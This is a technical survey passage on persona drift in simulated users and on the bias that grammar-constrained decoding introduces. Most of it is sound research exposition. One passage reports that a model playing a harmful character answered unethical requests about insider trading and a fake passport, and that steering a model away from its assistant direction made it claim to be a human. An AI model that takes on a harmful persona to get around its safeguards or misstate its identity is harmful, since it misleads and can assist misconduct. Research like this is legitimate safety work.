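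Some of the 17-point drop reflects the simulated user's behavior rather than a weakness in the assistant. In mathematics, the score fell from 85 to 46 percent, but UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5 percent of the facts in each problem, compared with 97.1 percent for the GPT-4o user. Every fact was necessary, so in some conversations the assistant had no way to find the answer. In programming, the two users revealed nearly equal shares of the facts, and the score fell only from 70 to 63 percent. But in 45.5 percent of the programming conversations, UserLM-8b added requirements, such as a new name for the function, that might cause a working program to fail its tests.

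The researchers also had to constrain the realistic simulated user. They blocked "I," "You" and "Here" as opening words, prevented the model from ending conversations, and discarded messages that were longer than 25 words or repeated earlier text. Real users do forget facts and change their minds, so 57.4 percent may well be a better forecast of GPT-4o's performance in practice, but it reflects more than how well GPT-4o copes with unusual phrasing.

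### Fading attention to the instruction

A role usually exists only in a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. One theory is that this instruction loses influence as more text follows it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long a model keeps following its instruction. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French or to sound very happy. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a small program scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

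Over 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Kenneth Li and colleagues then measured how much attention the smaller Llama 2 7B gave to the tokens of its system prompt. The prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, but was sharply lower by the time it wrote the next one. If attention were only spreading over more tokens, the share would shrink a little with each new token. The researchers attribute this pattern to the partner's text, which brings something new into the model's internal representation, while the model's own text stays close to the prompt. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer. The measurements come from one attention head in 12 conversations, and the researchers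 say the results show only that fading attention and drift occur together.

To get closer to a cause, they changed the attention directly. Suppose the prompt receives a share π of a head's attention. Their method, split-softmax, raises that share to

π′ = π^k

where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. The model then followed its instruction better, at some cost to its score on the MMLU knowledge test. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages.

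This shows that more attention to an instruction makes a model follow it better, but not that fading attention caused the drift, since a boost could help whatever the cause was. The timing of the benefit also fits the theory poorly. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later, when attention should have faded most.

Some kinds of instruction fade faster than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 trials. Compliance with rules against doing something fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100 percent. The paper's explanation is that required actions leave examples in the model's own earlier messages, whereas obeying a rule such as "never mention prices" leaves none. If that is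 right, the user's role should be hard to hold, because much of it consists of avoiding things such as giving advice, summing up or offering further help.

### Role labels and imitation

When two models talk to each other, each one's lapses become part of the other's context. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about transactions. An agent dropped its role and mirrored its partner's in up to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model and subject. The rate was still 32.8 percent for reasoning models, and more reasoning effort didn't lower it. This mirroring appeared as conversations grew to seven or more agent turns, much later than the lapses in the role test.

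*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) gives an example of a model slipping from the role of client into that of adviser. The model plays someone overwhelmed by financial planning and asks another model for help. When the other model suggests working out some goals, the client replies, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By its seventh message, the client is telling its adviser, "I'm here for you."

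They suspect that part of the problem lies in how the software labels the transcript. If both models receive the transcript with the same role labels, the advice given to the model playing the client can appear under the "assistant" label, which normally marks that model's own words. It is then natural for the model to continue giving advice.

To remedy echoing, Luo and Laban store the conversation with neutral speaker names, then relabel the speakers as "self" and "partner" for each model. The words, their order and the models stay the same. They tested three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus) in all nine combinations of client and adviser. Human readers found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pair, and in none with the relabelled one.

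Since only the labelling changed, this is good evidence that bad labels cause echoing in this set-up. The true rate after relabelling may not be exactly zero, however. An automated judge flagged between 3 and 24 percent of the relabelled conversations, and the human readers overruled it every time. The paper also describes the human check in two ways, once as covering every relabelled conversation and once as covering only those the judge had flagged. If the readers checked only the flagged conversations, they could have missed echoing in the others.

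Labels probably aren't the whole cause. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the echoing they found wasn't merely a result of poor experimental design. Luo and Laban also hypothesize that assistant training makes the client revert to giving help, and that each model imitates the other's lapses until both sound alike. Their experiment doesn't separate these hypotheses. One way to do so would be to plant a lapse in one model's messages and measure how much more often the other then lapses.

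Relabelling also did much less to keep the client's personality stable than to keep it in its role, so a model can apparently stay in its role and still lose the character it is supposed to play. The researchers asked the client at intervals how it coped with stress, what it valued and what motivated it, and compared the answers with those it had given before the conversation. Relabelling reduced the change in the answers in most cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its effect on DeepSeek's stated motivation was indistinguishable from chance.

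### An assistant direction inside the model

A third line of research looks for the assistant role in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. They subtracted the average over all the characters from the activations of the model behaving normally, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a model's activations lie along this direction, the more closely the model resembles its usual assistant role.

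Adding this direction to the activations, or subtracting it, changed the models' behaviour, so the link is causal. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the direction, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing activations toward the assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

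The evidence about drift is weaker, and most of it concerns drift in the opposite direction. The researchers ran conversations of up to 15 turns between the models and simulated users. Models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was programming or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend heavily on the latest message, although this is a correlation and each message also reflects the conversation before it.

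In one case that does resemble role reversion, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its activations moved far from the assistant end, and moved further when the user asked about the character's invented background. Requests for explanations and practical advice brought them back. Qwen had answered the earlier unethical questions in every rerun, but after enough of these requests it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues call this an assistant attractor. If it is common, a model playing any other role is at risk of reverting to the assistant role whenever its partner's messages look like ordinary requests for help.

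Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the user's role directly in a model's activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the average difference in activations between the two. Because each pair of reflections was about the same conversation, differences in subject matter should mostly cancel out.

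Steering along this direction again changed what the model wrote. The model received goals such as assembling flat-pack furniture, with no instruction to write like a user. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much they resembled a real user's, its requests scored 1.51 without steering, 3.76 with strong steering towards the user and 1.05 with equally strong steering towards the assistant. Most of the assistant-like traits measured, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed only modestly away from the user direction.

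Across 3,150 simulated tutoring sessions, stronger user-role activation correlated with greater similarity to real students (r = 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length). In a different set of 100 conversations, the activation fell as turns accumulated, as we'd expect if the model were slipping back towards the assistant role. However, the activation is an imperfect measure of how well a model plays a particular person. Detailed descriptions of how a user writes also lowered it, yet adding a student's profile made the tutoring simulations more realistic.

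### Reminders and corrections

The three mechanisms suggest different remedies, and prompting is the easiest to apply because it works on models whose internals are private. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models rated the visible symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

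Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, so most of the symptoms disappeared. There were no human students for comparison, and a real student might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation had moved on. Still, a drop of nearly three-quarters suggests that newer models also have trouble staying in character.

The researchers tried three kinds of intervention, each visible to the model for a single reply:

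- A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt slowed the later decline by 22 to 27 percent.
- Repeating the whole description of the student slowed it by 35 to 38 percent.
- A specific instruction slowed it by 87 percent. Another model wrote it after comparing the student's recent ratings with the first ones, for example telling the student to show more restlessness.

Timing the reminders by monitoring the ratings worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule. The effects were also brief. When reminders gave the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points in intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 in intervals without one, although the second figure includes the steep decline at the start.

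The 87 percent figure covers only the period after the interventions could begin to work, and much of the loss had already happened by then. When the loss is measured from the first rating to the last, the specific instructions reduced it by about 61 percent, from 19.9 points to 7.7. The model that wrote the instructions also had access to the 18 questionnaire items that determined the final score, so it may have taught the student to show the listed symptoms without making it more convincing in other ways.

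Leins and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models can still describe their persona correctly when asked, even after their spontaneous behaviour has drifted from it. Luo and Laban measured personality through direct questions, so the real drift may have been larger than they measured.

### Comparing the remedies

No one has tested all the remedies on the same task. The table gives the most relevant result for each remedy, and the sizes of the changes aren't comparable across measures.

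| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminders on a fixed schedule (Leins and colleagues) | Symptom points lost over 28 messages | 16.0 instead of 19.9 |
| Whole description repeated on a fixed schedule (same experiment) | Symptom points lost over 28 messages | 13.1 instead of 19.9 |
| Specific instructions (same experiment) | Symptom points lost over 28 messages | 7.7 instead of 19.9 |
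| History relabelled for each speaker (Luo and Laban) | Conversations with echoing | 0% instead of 9–82% |
| Steering towards the user (Jeong and colleagues) | Similarity to real students, from 1 to 5 | 2.73 instead of 2.61 |
| Limiting activations (Lu and colleagues) | Harmful replies when prompted to play a harmful character | Nearly 60% fewer |
| Training on user messages (Naous and colleagues) | User's role kept in the second message | 94% instead of 63% for a prompted assistant of the same size |

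Relabelling is the obvious first step because it takes almost no effort and removes a fault that prompting would otherwise have to compensate for. A fixed format can also help. Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to 9 percent by having agents give structured responses at selected points.

Steering barely improved realism, and it had side effects. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7 percent of their messages and the unsteered simulator in 39.4 percent, but strong steering raised the simulator's rate to 57.2 percent. A written profile of the individual student worked far better. The profile, along with step-by-step reasoning and a target message length, brought similarity to 3.50 without steering. When Jeong and colleagues combined strong steering with a profile of the student's writing style, similarity fell from 3.49 to 3.20, because steering toward users in general overrode the traits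 of the individual student.

Limiting activations is a gentler form of steering, since it acts only when a model strays too far. At selected layers, Lu and colleagues replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 2 and the limit is 5, the formula adds 3v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. The harmful replies decreased without any loss on four tests of general ability.

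But this method holds a model in the assistant's role, and a simulated user needs to stay out of that role. Swapping "min" for "max" in the formula would set an upper limit and keep a model away from the assistant end. Lu and colleagues mention that option but don't test it on a simulated user. It might not work well, because many different characters lie far from the assistant, and strong steering away from the assistant often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

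Training a model for the role is the best-supported remedy for immediate reversion, and it may help in longer conversations too. Leins and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning over several turns reduced inconsistency in simulated people by more than 55 percent. UserLM-8b has not been tested in long conversations. Its training examples were limited to 2,048 tokens, so by the twentieth turn the length of the conversation would probably put it out of distribution again.

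## How token-by-token constraints distort the output distribution

Programs that call a language model often need its reply in an exact format such as JSON, where one missing brace can make the reply unusable. Constrained decoding prevents such errors by blocking tokens that would break the format. However, it also changes which valid replies the model gives, and it can lead the model to write text that it would otherwise almost never produce.

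### Masking and rescaling

A developer first describes the format as a grammar, which is a set of rules for what counts as valid text, or as a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain. Each time the model has computed its next-token probabilities, three steps follow before the program draws a token:

1. A parser, which keeps track of the current place in the grammar, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text.
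2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, the feasible mass, so that they add up to 1 again.

In symbols, the feasible mass at position t is

α_t = Σ p(a | x_<t), over the allowed tokens a

The model's distribution p becomes a new distribution q, which gives each allowed token the probability

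q(a | x_<t) = p(a | x_<t) / α_t

A token is allowed if at least one valid text continues with it, however improbable that text is. The parser checks tokens against the grammar without any information about what the model is likely to write next.

Masking doesn't guarantee a valid result, because a model can keep adding allowed tokens without ever completing the text. Dang, Song and colleagues, in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give the example of a model that keeps opening braces until it reaches its output limit. In their tests on software commands in JSON, masking produced valid output about 95 percent of the time, even with 16 candidate texts per request. A stricter mask, which also blocks tokens that leave too little room to finish, raised this to 100 percent and added almost no time.

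### What masking costs

The KL divergence measures how far q is from p at one step. For every allowed token, q(a)/p(a) is 1/α, so

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) ) = log(1/α)

The yes-or-no form described earlier had a feasible mass α of 0.03, so the distortion is ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If every token is allowed, α is 1 and the distortion is zero.

Over a whole text, the probabilities multiply:

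q(x) = p(x) / (α_1 × α_2 × … × α_T)

Masking therefore multiplies the probability of each valid text by 1/∏α. The average cost is the sum of the costs at each step, over texts drawn from q:

D(q ‖ p) = E_q [ Σ log(1/α_t) ]

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum a projection tax. They also point out that at each step, q is the closest distribution to p that uses only allowed tokens. But choosing the closest distribution at every step can still give a poor result for the whole text.

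The natural baseline for masking is the model's own distribution, p, conditioned on validity. We could sample from this conditional distribution by letting the model write freely and keeping only the valid texts. If the model writes a valid text with probability Z, each valid text x has conditional probability p(x)/Z, so the relative probabilities of valid texts don't change. The conditional distribution's divergence from p is log(1/Z), the lowest possible for any method that always produces valid text. Any divergence above that minimum measures how far masking has moved from the conditional distribution.

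### A small example

Suppose a model starts its text with A 90 percent of the time and with B otherwise. Only 1 percent of its continuations after A are valid, while all of its continuations after B are valid.

| First token | Model's probability | Probability of this start and a valid text | Conditioned on validity | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

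Without masking, the model writes a valid text 10.9 percent of the time, and only about 8 percent of those valid texts (0.9/10.9) begin with A. With masking, 90 percent of texts still begin with A. Both letters are allowed at the first step, so the feasible mass is 1 and masking changes nothing. The feasible mass drops to 0.01 only after A is chosen, and masking then makes the few valid continuations 100 times as likely.

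The divergence from the original model is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, after A and zero after B, for an average of 4.14 nats. The minimum is ln(1/0.109), or 2.22 nats. The difference of about 1.9 nats comes entirely from choosing A too often.

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in code completion. A model had to complete a call to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that computes the rank of a matrix. Its most likely completion, at 57.44 percent, was matrix_rank, which the installed version no longer had. The second most likely, at 19.21 percent, was the correct replacement, linalg.matrix_rank. Only 0.2 percent went to matrix_power, which computes something else. With masking, the model produced matrix_power 57.7 percent of the time. The parser had to allow "matrix" because some valid names start with it. After "matrix_", the model put 99.59 percent of its probability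 on "rank", which the software blocked, and most of the rest on "power".

Masking can also stop a model from following simple instructions. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the open model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, it gets this right about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The model chose 0 first about half the time, which left 00000 as the only option. Only 30 percent of the constrained strings ended in 1.

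### When masking gives the right distribution

Let h be the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, would end up with a valid text. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for the next token is

p(a | x_<t, valid) = p(a | x_<t) × h(x_<t, a) / h(x_<t)

Masking replaces h with 1 for every allowed token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this gives the correct next-token probabilities only when h is the same for all allowed tokens. It also shows that the divergence between the masked and correct distributions at one step can't exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. In the example with A and B, that ratio is 100, so the limit is 4.61 nats, well above the actual divergence of 1.9 nats.

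Masking causes no distortion for a one-word answer, where every allowed token completes the text. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that for any level of probability on invalid texts, some model and some set of valid texts produce a large divergence. They describe the bias as universal, but their theorem doesn't establish that every constraint produces a large divergence.

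Calculating h would correct the distortion, but Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that calculating it exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient method. They could calculate h for small cases, so they measured how far masking was from the correct distribution using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With Qwen3-8B, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts. For strings of 16 balanced brackets, it was 0.996.

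The bracket result is extreme because the model had only about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid string without the mask. The JSON results are more relevant to ordinary software, although real schemas usually allow far more than 24 texts.

Serving software often combines masking with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a larger one checks them. Developers call speculative decoding lossless because it reproduces the larger model's distribution. Nie and colleagues show that when that distribution is masked, speculative decoding also reproduces the bias that masking introduces.

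### Improbable prefixes

Besides distorting how probability is divided among the valid texts, masking can force an unlikely token into the text. The model then has to continue from that token, and its later predictions may be worse than usual.

Reddy and colleagues give an example in which a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object that contains only the answer. Without the constraint, the model would start with ordinary words such as "The answer is". The software instead forces it to start with a brace, a quotation mark and the field name. The feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the constraint allows, stayed below 0.53 and was near zero for the early tokens. The model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14.

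Every valid reply in this example starts with the same forced tokens, so those tokens multiply the probability of every reply by the same factor. The masked distribution over answers should therefore be almost identical to the conditional one, and a perfect sampler would have made the same mistake. The error must come from what the model predicts after the forced opening. The strange opening may not be the cause, though, because the format also kept the model from working through the problem before answering.

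A low feasible mass is a poor measure of this kind of damage, because an opening can be improbable after a particular prompt and still be common in the training data. A brace with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, but models have trained on a lot of JSON and may continue perfectly well after it.

Misspelled text is much less likely to resemble the training data. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. With masking, the model began words that it could finish only by misspelling them, and wrote about "investiging computionl modeles". Within a few sentences, the text had worsened to "the cptures of th gnntl mind". Part of the problem was that the model chose word beginnings it couldn't complete correctly without an A. The misspellings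 accumulating in the context probably made the text worse too, but we can't tell from one sample by how much.

### Tokens that cross a boundary

A mask can force an unusual sequence of tokens even when the finished text looks normal. Grammars divide text into units such as names, numbers and brackets, and a model's tokens often don't line up with them. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) uses a program in which a function name is followed by an opening parenthesis and a brace. The model's vocabulary has a single token for those two characters. If the software generates the function call up to the parenthesis as one unit and the brace as the next, it blocks the combined token, and the model has to write two tokens where its training text nearly always had one. The characters are the same, but the model conditions on tokens, so the context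 is unfamiliar.

Their fix, token healing, lets the last token of a unit run past the boundary. The software then removes that token and requires the next one to begin with the part that belonged to the finished unit. In the example, the model can again choose the combined token.

The software also needs a signal that a unit is complete, because a rule for whole numbers, for example, allows any number of digits. Models have a special stop token, but they learned to use it at the end of a document and almost never produce it in the middle of a program. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore make each rule include the symbol that would naturally come next, such as a closing parenthesis, so the model ends the number with something it would normally write.

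Matching tokens to grammar units also takes time. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, earlier methods either took more than a second per token to compute the mask or needed over 30 minutes of preparation for each grammar.

### Rejection sampling and its cost

The simplest way to get the conditional distribution is to let the model write freely and discard its texts until one is valid. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about nine in the example with A and B. Melcer and colleagues point out that this number grows quickly with length. A 200-token text needs between seven and eight attempts on average if each token has a 1 percent chance of breaking the format, and about 28,500 if the chance is 5 percent.

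Ye and colleagues combine rejection with masking. Their algorithm generates a text with the mask, multiplies the feasible masses together, and accepts the text with a probability equal to the product. This cancels the factor that masking introduced:

( p(x) / ∏α ) × ∏α = p(x)

In the example, the algorithm accepts texts that start with A 1 percent of the time and texts that start with B every time, which gives the correct 8.3 percent for A. It still needs 1/Z attempts on average, but every attempt is valid, so after a fixed number of rejections it can draw a new batch and choose from it, using the products as weights. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as the number of rejections allowed grows.

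Ye and colleagues tested the method on 20 datasets where a model has to name an item from a fixed list, which in some cases has more than five million items. It beat ordinary masking on all of them and was up to 8.5 times faster. The speed comes from a separate improvement that checks only the model's most likely tokens, in parallel on the graphics processor.

### Learning from dead ends

Park and colleagues' algorithm, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), keeps an estimate of h for every prefix it has visited. All estimates start at 1, so ASAp draws its first sample the same way masking does. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and replaces each estimate with the average of the estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.

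If the first sample in the example starts with A, the algorithm finds that only 1 percent of the continuations were allowed. It lowers its estimate for A to 0.01 and picks A 8.3 percent of the time from then on. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values. But real grammars have a vast number of prefixes, and the algorithm corrects the estimates only for those it has visited. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the algorithm can take thousands of samples to start converging.

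When a token breaks the constraint, Melcer and colleagues' approximately aligned decoding lowers the probability estimates along the current text, then goes through the earlier tokens in order. It keeps each one with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, up to a maximum of 1. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement and continues from there, which usually preserves most of the text instead of starting again from the beginning.

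The result is approximate because the algorithm makes these corrections only after it runs into an error. Melcer and colleagues measured the remaining bias with an artificial model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When they banned every string starting with A except AAC, the divergence from the correct distribution was 0.384 with masking, 0.154 with their method and 0.001 with ASAp. When they allowed only four of the 27 strings, ASAp needed 3.6 model calls for each token of output, compared with 2.1 for their method and 1.7 for masking.

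The difference was larger in the task of writing without the letter A. ASAp produced only the words "History of Intelligence", apparently because it reached its limit of 2,000 model calls. Approximately aligned decoding produced normal paragraphs.

AdapTrack also backtracks, but it reconsiders earlier choices whenever it learns that some possible continuations are invalid, without waiting for the model to make an error. In the PyTorch case, blocking matrix_rank lowers the correct probability of the first token "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, about 0.9 percent, and otherwise goes back and picks something else, usually the start of the correct function. Yongmin Li and colleagues prove that the current text always follows the model's distribution given what the algorithm has learned so far about which prefixes are valid.

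On problems built to contain this trap, AdapTrack improved accuracy over masking by up to 361 percent in relative terms. The gains were up to 39 percent on real GitHub code that uses the same functions, and up to 7.8 and 6.4 percent on two general programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Each figure is the best result among several models. The smaller gains on real code and general tests suggest that severe traps are uncommon in everyday code.

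### Weighting several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several texts side by side, called particles. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Loula, LeBrun and colleagues extend each particle by one token with ordinary masking, then multiply its weight by the feasible mass at that step. When the weights become very uneven, the program resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights.

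With ten particles in the example, about nine start with A and one with B. After the next step, each A particle has a weight of 0.01 and the B particle has a weight of 1. B's share is then 1/1.09, or 91.7 percent, which is exactly its share under the correct distribution. But 35 percent of the time, none of the ten particles starts with B, and no weighting can recover B. The number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the correct distribution and the masked one.

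The method can also use checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. For database queries, Loula and colleagues checked that each column belongs to the table in the query. For molecules, they used a program that detects chemically invalid structures. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The weighted methods used ten particles.

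| Method | Database queries | Drug-like molecules | Planning goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.531 | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Masking | 0.559 | 0.189 | 0.086 |
| Masking, with weights | 0.597 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
| Weights, resampling and extra checks | 0.620 | 0.577 | 0.419 |

Masking did better than no constraint in all three tasks, despite its bias. Correcting the bias with weights added about four points for queries and molecules and nothing for planning goals. The large gains came with the extra checks and resampling. The check for planning goals also simulated a known correct plan, which a user wouldn't normally have. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias may be less serious in tasks like these than in ordinary prose.

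The extra checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also has to generate ten texts instead of one. Dang and colleagues try to get better results from fewer particles by estimating h with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model trained to imitate the language model. Generation became 3 to 10 times slower than without constraints, while masking alone added 8 percent to generation time. With 16 particles, accuracy on software commands rose from 69.7 to about 71.5 percent.

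### Predicting validity from the parser

One can estimate h with little compute by looking one token further ahead. Nie and colleagues tried this on brackets, where masking gave a distance of 0.418 from the correct distribution. Looking ahead reduced the distance only to 0.359, and it made the results worse for some JSON formats.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small logistic regression model to predict h instead. Their method, SHIM, uses information the masking software already has: the parser's current state, the partly written unit and the candidate next token. To collect training data, they let the language model write 1,000 texts freely for each grammar and record whether each one turned out valid. The regression learns to predict validity at every token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the predicted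 chance of a valid text, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Partly written units matter because tokens don't always match the units of the grammar. When a model has written "(bv" in one of the test grammars, the parser has processed only the parenthesis because the operator is incomplete. But the letters already narrow the options to three operators, and the next token may determine which one it is.

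The test used 14 grammars for short formulas and Mistral 7B. The divergences below are averages over the 14 published results.

| Method | KL divergence from the correct distribution | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |
| SHIM, using all three kinds of information | 0.038 | 2.52 |

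SHIM was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoids openings that lead to long forced endings. ASAp is guaranteed in theory to converge to the correct distribution, but with a limited number of samples it was further from that distribution than masking was. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes per text, and SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds.

SHIM came closer than masking to the correct distribution on three of four database queries, but did worse on the fourth, which combined two tables. Özgü and colleagues calculated the divergence only over valid texts that appeared among 1,000 free samples. This leaves out valid texts that the model would almost never write, which are the ones masking favours most. They didn't test whether the outputs were more often correct. The training also needs some valid examples, so 1,000 free samples would be useless for a format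 like Nie and colleagues' brackets, which the model gets right once in ten million attempts.

### Constraints as scores

Energy-based decoding gives up the strict mask. In Qin, Welleck and colleagues' *COLD Decoding* (2022), each requirement is a function f that scores a whole text, for fluency, for example, or for containing certain keywords. The probability of a text y is proportional to

exp( Σ λ_i f_i(y) )

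where the weights λ set the importance of each requirement. The method represents every position in the text as a vector of scores for all the words in the vocabulary, and improves all the positions together. At each round it moves the vectors in the direction that raises the total score and adds some random noise, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics. At the end it turns the vectors into words, choosing at each position from the language model's most likely candidates.

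The method can change earlier words to fit later ones, so it can replace an opening that has no good continuation. It can fill the gap in "The ___ has eight legs", where a model that writes from left to right would choose the animal before generating "eight legs". In a test that required a sentence linking the start and end of a story, human raters gave its output 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient-based method. But its scores only favor texts that meet a requirement and don't guarantee that the output will, so the method suits style and content better than JSON. It also samples from a distribution that depends on the chosen weights, rather than from the model's own distribution conditioned on validity.

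### What better sampling can't repair

Rejection sampling, ASAp, approximately aligned decoding, AdapTrack, sequential Monte Carlo and SHIM all aim to sample from the conditional distribution, exactly or approximately. This corrects the bias among valid texts and reduces the number of improbable prefixes when a more probable valid alternative exists. In the example, choosing B more often lowers the average surprisal from 4.14 to 2.22 nats. If every valid text begins with the same improbable tokens, however, these methods can't avoid them. The model still has to continue from that opening, and an exact sampler reproduces whatever the model predicts there.

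Dealing with that problem requires changing the model or its context, such as by letting the model draft an answer freely before the constraint applies. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on, so the forced contexts become part of its training distribution. On Gloss, one of the paper's tasks, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way scored between 0.55 and 0.56 with a single pass. Greedy decoding without this training scored 0.339, none of the sampling corrections did meaningfully better, and the full version of sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236 with ten particles. The training also rewarded the model for good answers, so some of the gain probably reflects greater skill at the task.

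## When format constraints harm or help answers

Masking changes a model's replies but doesn't necessarily make them worse. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether required formats make models less accurate, partly because they have compared different things.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same problems under four increasingly strict conditions. The models answered in ordinary prose, answered in prose and then converted the reply to a format, answered a prompt that asked for a format such as JSON, or ran in JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure valid JSON. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects that people swap.

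Accuracy on these tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. But on classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat prose. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode kept the models from giving answers that weren't on the list.

GPT-3.5 did worse on the last-letter task in JSON mode because it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it had to answer before working through the problem.

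Another test, on GSM8K, used no masking. GPT-3.5 scored 76.0 percent in prose and 74.7 percent when the prompt asked only for JSON, but 49.3 percent when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87.0 to 23.4 percent when the prompt specified the fields. Claude's result is hard to interpret because about 60 percent of its JSON replies contained parsing errors. GPT-3.5 almost never made such errors, so its drop must have another cause.

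*Say What You Mean* is a rebuttal from .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding. In it, Kurt objected that the prompts for prose and JSON weren't comparable. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields.

Kurt also criticised the scoring, in which Claude 3 Haiku extracted the final answer from each reply. On one set of saved last-letter replies from Llama 3 8B, the score was 35 percent with a strict text pattern, 57 percent with Claude and 61 percent with a more flexible set of patterns. The choice of parser alone could change the score by 26 points.

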